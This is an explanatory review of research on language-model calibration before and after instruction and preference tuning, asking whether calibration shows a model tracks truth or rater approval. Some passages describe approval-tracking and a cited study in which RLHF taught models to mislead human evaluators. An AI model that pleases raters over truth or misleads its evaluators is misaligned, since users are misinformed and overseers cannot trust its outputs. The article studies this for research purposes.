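# Calibration before and after preference tuning as evidence that a language model tracks truth

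## Calibration, preference tuning and the question of truth or approval

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to possible answers match how often those answers are right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Models fresh from their initial training are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but after the further training that makes them into assistants, they often are not. This contrast became widely known in 2023, when OpenAI reported it for GPT-4. Much of the later training relies on people's judgements of which responses they prefer, so one might suspect that a model that loses calibration used to follow what is true and now follows what people approve of. It is far from obvious whether calibration, or its loss, can support that conclusion.

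Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public documentation of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of it. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

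### From base model to assistant

Developers make a base model by pretraining. They run a network over a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The resulting model does little besides continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models respond to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base then continues with a governor, a senator and fragments of web-page text, while Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

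Post-training covers all tuning after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example requests paired with good replies. Preference tuning comes next, most famously as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, usually an adapted language model, learns from these choices to give each response a score r, so that the probability of people preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a reward model. It raises the chosen response's probability, relative to the starting model, more than the rejected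 response's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass.

Preference data are only a loose guide to correctness. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A preference label therefore records the raters' approval, which is evidence of truth only to the extent that they could recognise the truth and cared about it.

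Released assistants have rarely had preference tuning alone. The Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. Several recipes from 2026 train a number of specialist models before distilling them into one. Researchers who compare a base model with the finished assistant therefore cannot attribute a change in calibration to preference tuning without examining the stages in between.

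### Measuring calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. A finite test can't check every p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compute the accuracy and mean confidence in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

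Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 100 of them, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

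Now suppose that the same model attached 65% confidence to every answer. It is right on 130 answers in 200, which is 65%, so its ECE is zero. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point with a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time.

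*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who put the chance of rain at 30% every time would be calibrated, and would score 0.42 on what is now called the Brier score, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, because they generally put the chance above 30% when it rained and below 30% when it didn't. The usual modern form of the score, which halves those figures, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

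AUROC ignores the size of the confidences and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three measures can disagree about the same 200 answers:

| Confidence attached to the 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
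| 65% on all | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 70% on one half, 60% on the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The constant model beats the original on ECE and even on the Brier score, where the original's overconfidence hurts it more than its modest ability to sort right answers from wrong ones helps. Lowering 90% to 70% removes the calibration error without changing the AUROC. A model with a higher ECE after preference tuning may therefore still sort answers as well as before, but with inflated confidence. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting a single parameter was surprisingly effective at restoring calibration in image and document classifiers on most datasets. If such a simple adjustment can fix a model's miscalibration, that miscalibration is weak evidence that the model has stopped tracking the truth.

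### Token, semantic and stated confidence

Confidence can mean several things. Token confidence is the probability that the model gives to the token that encodes its answer. This works well when the answer is a single letter from A to D, but it is harder to apply to free text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model for the capital of France. The model may reply with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probabilities of the separate tokens do not add up in any obvious way to a confidence in Paris. They therefore use semantic confidence, which they measure by sampling many answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group. If seven samples in ten mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 70%. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in its reply,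 as a number or in words such as "I am fairly sure".

A model can be calibrated in one of these senses and badly miscalibrated in another. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token confidence (averaged over the answer's tokens) for the same answers from five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets. Stated confidence had a mean ECE of 0.433 and token confidence about 0.31. Which measure had the higher AUROC depended on the prompt used to read the token probabilities. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while token confidence had 0.568 when the researchers read the probabilities after the bare question and 0.757 when they read them after the prompt that had produced the answers. With that change of prompt, mean token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732, going from underconfidence in most settings to overconfidence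 in all. Its mean ECE barely moved, because ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examines, nearly orthogonal to the signal for the confidence they state. A finding that tuning "destroys calibration" should therefore specify which confidence became miscalibrated and how the experimenters measured it. When stated confidence is poorly calibrated, the fault might be in what the model reports, while the information behind it survives.

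### When a result counts as evidence

Under the truth-tracking hypothesis, a model's answers vary with what is true, even where the people judging them would be wrong. Under the approval-tracking hypothesis, they vary with what raters or users would endorse, whether or not it is true. Both hypotheses are about how the model would answer if the truth differed from people's opinion, and neither assumes that the model wants anything.

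A result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls this principle the General Law of Likelihood. So even if a truth-tracker would have produced a result, that result favours truth-tracking to any useful degree only if an approval-tracker probably would not have produced it.

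Suppose raters are right on 90 of 100 questions and wrong on the other ten. An ideal truth-tracker answers all 100 correctly. An ideal approval-tracker always gives the raters' answer, so it gets 90 right. The two systems give the same answers on those 90, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by their answers to the other ten. Suppose a more realistic truth-tracker would get eight of those ten right and a more realistic approval-tracker would get two. Each correct answer among the ten is then four times more likely if the system tracks truth than if it tracks approval, and three correct answers, if independent, are 64 times more likely.

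A test of ten questions drawn at random from the 100 will miss all the informative ones about a third of the time. Overall accuracy may not distinguish the two trackers either, since a truth-tracker that makes ten mistakes of its own also scores 90. If the raters, or people who share their errors, wrote the answer key, the approval-tracker scores 100 and the ideal truth-tracker scores 90.

Calibration alone also fails to show that a model tracks truth rather than approval. The approval-tracker is right on 90 of 100 answers, so if it attaches 90% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero. Requiring a respectable AUROC would rule out this version, since it gives constant confidence like the constant model. But raters disagree, and an approval-tracker could instead set its confidence to the share of raters who endorse an answer. If majorities of 70% are right 70% of the time, and larger majorities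 are right correspondingly more often, that system is calibrated and also separates right answers from wrong ones, even though it only follows opinion.

A similar worry applies to base models, which have had no preference tuning. They are trained to predict text that people wrote, so where most writers share a mistake, the most likely continuation may well repeat it. Good calibration before tuning could therefore come from tracking what people write, which is close to the truth on most questions but not on the ones needed to test whether a model tracks truth.

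The assumption that raters are right nine times in ten is, if anything, generous. In the experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged over 40% of question-answering outputs and 31% of programs even before RLHF. Frequent errors give an experimenter more questions on which the true answer differs from the one raters approve. But it is hard to determine what raters approve. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Opinion may be less settled on harm than on matters of fact, but an experimenter who wants to predict what an approval-tracking model would do still has to specify whose approval it tracks.

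Researchers have looked for three kinds of evidence that a language model tracks truth. The first is calibration before and after preference tuning. The second comes from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe may find a direction in these activations that separates true statements from false ones. The third is consistency, meaning whether a model keeps to its answer when someone rewords the question. For all three, the challenge is to find cases where following opinion would have led to a different result from tracking truth.

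## Anthropic's 2022 study of whether models know what they know

Many of the measures researchers use for a language model's confidence come from a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They first measured the models' confidence in the lettered options of multiple-choice questions, then had the models judge their own written answers, and finally trained them to estimate whether they could answer a question. A brief side experiment on a model after RLHF bears directly on how preference tuning affects calibration.

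### Lettered options

The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and from MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Each prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter as the answer. Using letters avoids the problem of paraphrase, and calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole option.

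The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, even on LogiQA, which is difficult for language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt began with five worked examples from the same test. The researchers found no noticeable correlation between calibration and accuracy across the BIG-bench tasks, so easy questions alone don't explain the good results.

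Newer base models show the same thing. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 on MMLU for six open base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed ECE from the confidence in all four options, while Kadavath and colleagues used only the top option, which gives a higher figure.

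A model can do well on such questions by comparing the listed options, without estimating whether each is right on its own. To prevent this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell considerably and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and twenty worked examples did not fix this. A model that has learned to predict exam papers would do the same if exam writers seldom make "none of the above" the right answer, but the study did not test that explanation.

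Presenting one option at a time worked better. The researchers took the correct option and one random wrong option from each BIG-bench question, and asked the model separately whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

### P(True): judging its own answers

The same true-or-false question works for open questions, which have no listed options. The model first writes an answer. In a second prompt, it is shown the question with that answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The researchers tried this on trivia questions (TriviaQA), passages with a missing last word (Lambada), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

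Without worked examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Its values were usually close to 50%, and in arithmetic nearly all answers got more than 50%, including the wrong ones. Still, right answers tended to get higher values than wrong ones. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so P(True) already contained much of the information about which answers were correct, but on the wrong scale. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when answers were short. The answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall.

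Kadavath and colleagues suspected that models may be overconfident about their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later tested this in instruction-tuned chat models by presenting the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. A chat model's confidence therefore depends partly on who seems to have given the answer, which doesn't affect whether the answer is true. The tuned models also had a higher expected calibration error for P(True) than their base versions in all six cases, and in Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.02 to 0.65.

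P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones much better on some tasks than on others. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables, which is close to guessing. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers well. It barely moved when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer. A measure of expected approval ought to rise when the user agrees, so this is mild evidence that P(True) measures something else.

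### P(IK): predicting whether it can answer

P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, estimated before the model has proposed any answer. For each training question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They added a small output layer to the model and trained both together to predict these targets from the question. The model therefore learned to estimate P(IK) through training that relied on an answer key, and the researchers could not have obtained these estimates directly from the base model.

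To test whether P(IK) still works on kinds of question absent from its training, the researchers trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The results for the largest model were as follows.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
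|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia was even better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse because its calibration did not carry over. On Lambada it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%.

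P(IK) also changed with material in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it on questions without any such material. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Good hints for maths problems also raised P(IK). Misleading hints raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

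The researchers also tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for language models in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly (650 for model A and 826 for model B). Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the differences were only five to seven percentage points.

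Later work has mostly confirmed that this part is small. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. Over whole test sets, the other model's activations generally worked about as well, since the two models both succeeded or both failed on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths.

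Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar divide between facts and maths. A linear probe trained on trivia predicted which questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals a model would get right. It beat predictors that used only the text of the question, but on GSM8K maths problems its predictions were close to chance.

Further training can also leave such estimates out of date. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught seven models new facts and asked them before and after whether they could answer particular questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, while the AUROC of the models' yes-or-no judgements fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy went from 39% to 51% and AUROC from 0.739 to 0.519. Training the judgement afterwards repaired it and kept most of the accuracy gain. A model's judgements of what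 it can answer may thus become less reliable without any preference tuning, simply because other training has changed what it can answer.

### What a temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues tuned their base models with RLHF, following the method in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The tuned models looked badly miscalibrated. Adjusting only the temperature largely fixed their calibration on three different evaluations, with the same value of 2.5 for all three.

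A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities, and the temperature T divides every logit first:

p(option i) = e^(z_i / T) / [e^(z_1 / T) + e^(z_2 / T) + … + e^(z_K / T)]

At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature brings the options closer together, and a lower one pushes them apart. Here is an invented question with four options:

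| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.913 | 0.075 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Probability at T = 2.5 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

If the model is right on 61% of questions like this one, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points at T = 1 and calibrated at T = 2.5. It answers A at both temperatures. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and a larger logit always gives a larger probability, so temperature cannot change the ranking of the options within a question. It also cannot change the model's accuracy, as long as the model answers with the top option. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a model's predictions.

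Temperature can, however, change how different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 55% to the top option of a two-option question and 60% to the top option of a four-option question, with the rest spread evenly. At T = 2.5 these become 52% and 38%, which reverses the order of the two questions. Such changes can raise or lower the AUROC across questions.

Adjusting the temperature repaired these models' calibration, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated their confidence and left much of the information behind it intact. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by the overconfidence, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever gets the most reward. If A is the best answer 61% of the time, a model that always answers A gets more reward than one that answers A 61% of the time. This holds whether the reward is for being right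 or for pleasing a rater, so one cannot tell from overconfidence after RLHF whether the model has learned to be right or to please raters.

The earlier Anthropic paper had found a similar effect on a test of gender bias, where its RLHF models behaved much like comparable models without RLHF at a temperature of about 0.6. Undoing that effect would take a temperature of about 1.7 (1/0.6) instead of 2.5. The comparison is rough because the measurements differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that one temperature suits every task.

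Later results with a single temperature are mixed. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted a single temperature to a general set of instructions and replies. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this lowered the ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270, whereas predicting a separate temperature for each token lowered it to 0.125. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, report better results for a temperature fitted with human labels. On TriviaQA, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.173 to 0.023. It also worked well for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, but on MMLU that model's ECE fell only from 0.257 to 0.226. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot fix.

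Adjusting the temperature also can't restore an answer that tuning has changed. Suppose preference tuning moves a model from the right answer to a popular wrong one on two questions in every hundred, with the same confidence as before. The ECE then changes by at most 0.02, which would be hard to see in a reliability diagram. Yet those are the questions where the true answer differs from the one raters approve of. If a single temperature restores calibration, that is good evidence against a wholesale loss of information, but weak evidence that the model still gives the true answer when raters would prefer a false one.

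### Accepted truth

Kadavath and colleagues write that P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". They acknowledge as limitations that pretraining is a form of imitating people and that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say. Good calibration therefore doesn't show whether a model is tracking the truth or what humans say when the answer key agrees with accepted opinion.

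Some of the tests involve sums or Python functions, which can be checked without relying on opinion. A base model is unlikely to have seen the result of every five-digit addition in training, so doing well on these sums requires more than repeating what people have written. But anyone who works out a sum carefully gets the right result, so a model that predicts what careful people write would do as well as one that tracks the truth.

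TruthfulQA comes closer to separating truth from opinion, because many people would answer its questions wrongly. A model whose confidence simply matched each answer's popularity would be overconfident in popular falsehoods. The large base models were well calibrated when they could see the options, which is evidence against their confidence simply matching popularity. It is much weaker evidence against their following well-informed opinion, since people who know better have also written about common misconceptions.

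TruthfulQA scores after tuning are ambiguous in the same way. RLHF raised them significantly in the earlier Anthropic paper, so preference tuning does not always push a model towards common misconceptions. But the raters had been told that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should choose helpful and honest responses. If they recognised the falsehoods, a model that only produced what they would approve of would also have improved.

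## GPT-4 before and after post-training, and attempts to reproduce the result

The evidence that GPT-4 lost calibration comes from two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One shows the pretrained model and the other the post-trained model, both tested on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI took the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence in the four options, sorted these confidences into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The plots give an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

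These figures count all four options, which makes 0.074 a larger error than it looks. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, puts all its probability on one option each time, and is right 85 times. The 100 options it chose have a confidence of 100% and 85% are correct, a gap of 0.15. The other 300 have a confidence of zero and 5% are correct, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075. GPT-4's base model scored 86.4% on MMLU as a whole. If the post-trained model did about as well on the subset, its ECE of 0.074 is roughly what it would get by putting all its probability on its first choice every time. If only the chosen option counted, the same overconfidence would give an ECE of about 0.15.

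The second plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. But OpenAI attributes the loss of calibration to post-training as a whole and gives no details of the data or method, so the plots cannot show which stage was responsible.

### Worse calibration, better TruthfulQA

Post-training also made GPT-4 more truthful by one measure. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI observed large improvements after RLHF. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes" rather than the answer that repeats the proverb. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average.

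GPT-4 could improve on TruthfulQA while becoming less calibrated because a TruthfulQA score depends only on which option the model ranks first, whereas calibration depends on how much probability that option gets. If the loss of calibration meant that GPT-4 had turned from truth to popular opinion, it should have chosen popular falsehoods more often, but it chose them less often. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 had turned towards truth either, because the raters may have recognised the falsehoods, as with Anthropic's RLHF models. OpenAI also did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

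### What readers made of the plots

Readers disagreed about what the plots meant. In one online discussion, a reader assumed that OpenAI had asked the model how sure it was, and concluded that RLHF had taught it to exaggerate because that would earn a higher reward. Others replied that the plots showed next-token probabilities, not stated confidence. A base model's probability of writing "A" can serve as an estimate of the probability that A is correct, or at least that A is the answer one would find on the internet. RLHF trains the model to choose a response, and a helpful assistant always gives the most likely answer, so its token probabilities will look overconfident even though it has made no claim about its confidence.

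The reply is persuasive on the main point, because raters see the text of a response and not the probabilities behind it. An inflated probability therefore earns reward only by making the model give its best answer more often. But, as one reader objected, the reply doesn't explain why GPT-4's errors after RLHF were much smaller at confidences of 10% to 40% than at 60% to 90%. Even if the model isn't exaggerating to anyone, training may have overwritten good estimates with bad ones. To find out whether that happens, and at which stage, researchers needed models whose training they could inspect or repeat.

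### Overconfidence without preference tuning

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with two families of assistants built on them, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. On MMLU with five worked examples, the 33-billion-parameter Llama had an accuracy of 57.8% and a mean confidence of 58.0%. Vicuna, tuned on example conversations without RLHF, had an accuracy of 58.6% and a mean confidence of 76.3%. A model can therefore become overconfident by almost 18 percentage points without preference tuning.

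Averaged over seven tasks, every assistant had a higher ECE than its base model, whatever its size. Worked examples greatly improved the calibration of the base models but hardly changed that of the assistants. To explain the difference, He and colleagues split the probability of an answer into two factors:

p(answer) = p(format) × p(answer | format)

The probability that a model's next token is A equals the chance that it replies in the expected format, for instance by starting with a letter, multiplied by the chance that it then picks A. If these chances are 40% and 70% for a base model, the probability of A is only 28%. This looks like underconfidence but mostly reflects uncertainty about how to reply. Worked examples bring the first chance close to 100% and leave the second almost unchanged.

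Ideally, post-training would also change only the format. He et al. tested whether this is possible by training a 13-billion-parameter Llama to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with the answers presented as "(A)" and "(B)". One version learned only from the opening bracket, another only from the letter, and a third from both. On MMLU, the version trained on the bracket had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence as the base model with worked examples. The other two became overconfident. They were trained on correct answers to a simple task, not on people's opinions of responses, so this kind of overconfidence is not evidence that a model has learned to seek approval.

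In a separate comparison of training stages in 7-billion-parameter models, confidence rose at every stage, including an RLHF stage based on human preferences, whether or not accuracy rose too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found a less consistent pattern when they tuned LLaMA 7B. They measured calibration on predicting the next token of ordinary text, naming entities in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more tuning usually made it worse still. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. After one pass through the volunteers' data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its calibration deteriorated in later passes.

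RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly worsen calibration further, even after three passes. This is limited evidence that RLHF is harmless, because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA had prevented most of the damage in their instruction-tuning experiments, so it might have protected the model during RLHF too. The reward model also learned from responses ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people. The experiment does show that instruction tuning alone can damage calibration, which agrees with the result for Vicuna.

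### RLHF from two starting points

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, applied RLHF to LLaMA 7B and to a version they had first tuned on 12,379 example instructions. They compared RLHF with their own method, SuperHF, which uses the same kind of reward model without reinforcement learning. The language model generates a batch of responses and trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as an ordinary example, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

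They measured calibration on MMLU as the mean squared distance between the points of the reliability diagram and the diagonal, so a lower value means better calibration.

| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

RLHF improved calibration from the first starting point, plain LLaMA, and worsened it from the second. The typical distance from the diagonal, which is the square root of these numbers, fell from 15 to 13 percentage points in the first case and rose from 9 to 10 in the second. The improvement is weak evidence about the side effects of RLHF, because the training did not significantly raise that model's reward, which is what it was meant to do.

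The second row is more informative. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, both methods raised the reward. SuperHF raised it more, yet it improved calibration while RLHF made it slightly worse. If raising the reward were what harms calibration, SuperHF should have done more harm. The training method can evidently matter more for calibration than the size of the reward increase. Mukobi and colleagues suspect that SuperHF's supervised loss explains the difference, though they did not test this.

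Instruction tuning itself reduced calibration error here, from 0.0212 to 0.0081, whereas it usually made calibration worse in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, since Zhu and colleagues also found that a small amount of varied instruction data improved calibration on MMLU.

The change in calibration after post-training is larger in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the ECE on MMLU of six open models before and after post-training. They tested the tuned versions with the plain prompt used for the base models and again in the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's.

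| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added another 0.027, so the chat format accounts for only a small part of the increase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE over all four options, but their numbers fit an ECE for the top option better. Gemma 3 4B was right on 58% of questions in the chat format. If it had put all its probability on one option on every question, its ECE would be 0.42 for the top option and only 0.21 over all four. The figures in the table are therefore probably comparable with about 0.15 for GPT-4, not with 0.074.

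### Preference collapse and how to undo it

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would split its probability between the two 70 to 30. Models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to give the preferred response more than that, and may give the other almost none. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

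If this is right, preference tuning distorts a model's estimates of what people approve of as well as its estimates of what is true. A model that tracked approval perfectly would reflect the fact that 30% of people disagreed, and a collapsed model has lost that information too. But preference collapse can't be the whole explanation, because supervised training also made models overconfident in experiments by He and colleagues.

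Xiao and colleagues then ask when a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. Their threshold is the accuracy of the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable" regime, where perfect calibration is possible without losing accuracy. They give an upper bound on the ECE in this regime of twice the difference between the model's accuracy and the threshold, although a badly trained model can exceed it. A model above the threshold is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where the ECE is above zero by definition. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model, and it also depends on which models one allows. Using a model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gives an ECE of zero at any level of accuracy, as in the earlier example of 65% confidence on every answer.

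Xiao and colleagues briefly trained each of four tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other tests, using the correct letter as the target. They measured the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same tests and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in the training. For comparison, they rescaled each original model's outputs with a fitted temperature.

| Model | Same tests: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
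|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration more than adjusting the temperature did for all four models on the familiar tests, and for two of them on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on the familiar tests rose by one to four percentage points, so the gain in calibration came mostly from better confidence estimates, not new knowledge. On a set of response pairs, each model also gave the preferred response the higher probability slightly more often than before, so training could restore calibration in these models without sacrificing what they had learned about preferences.

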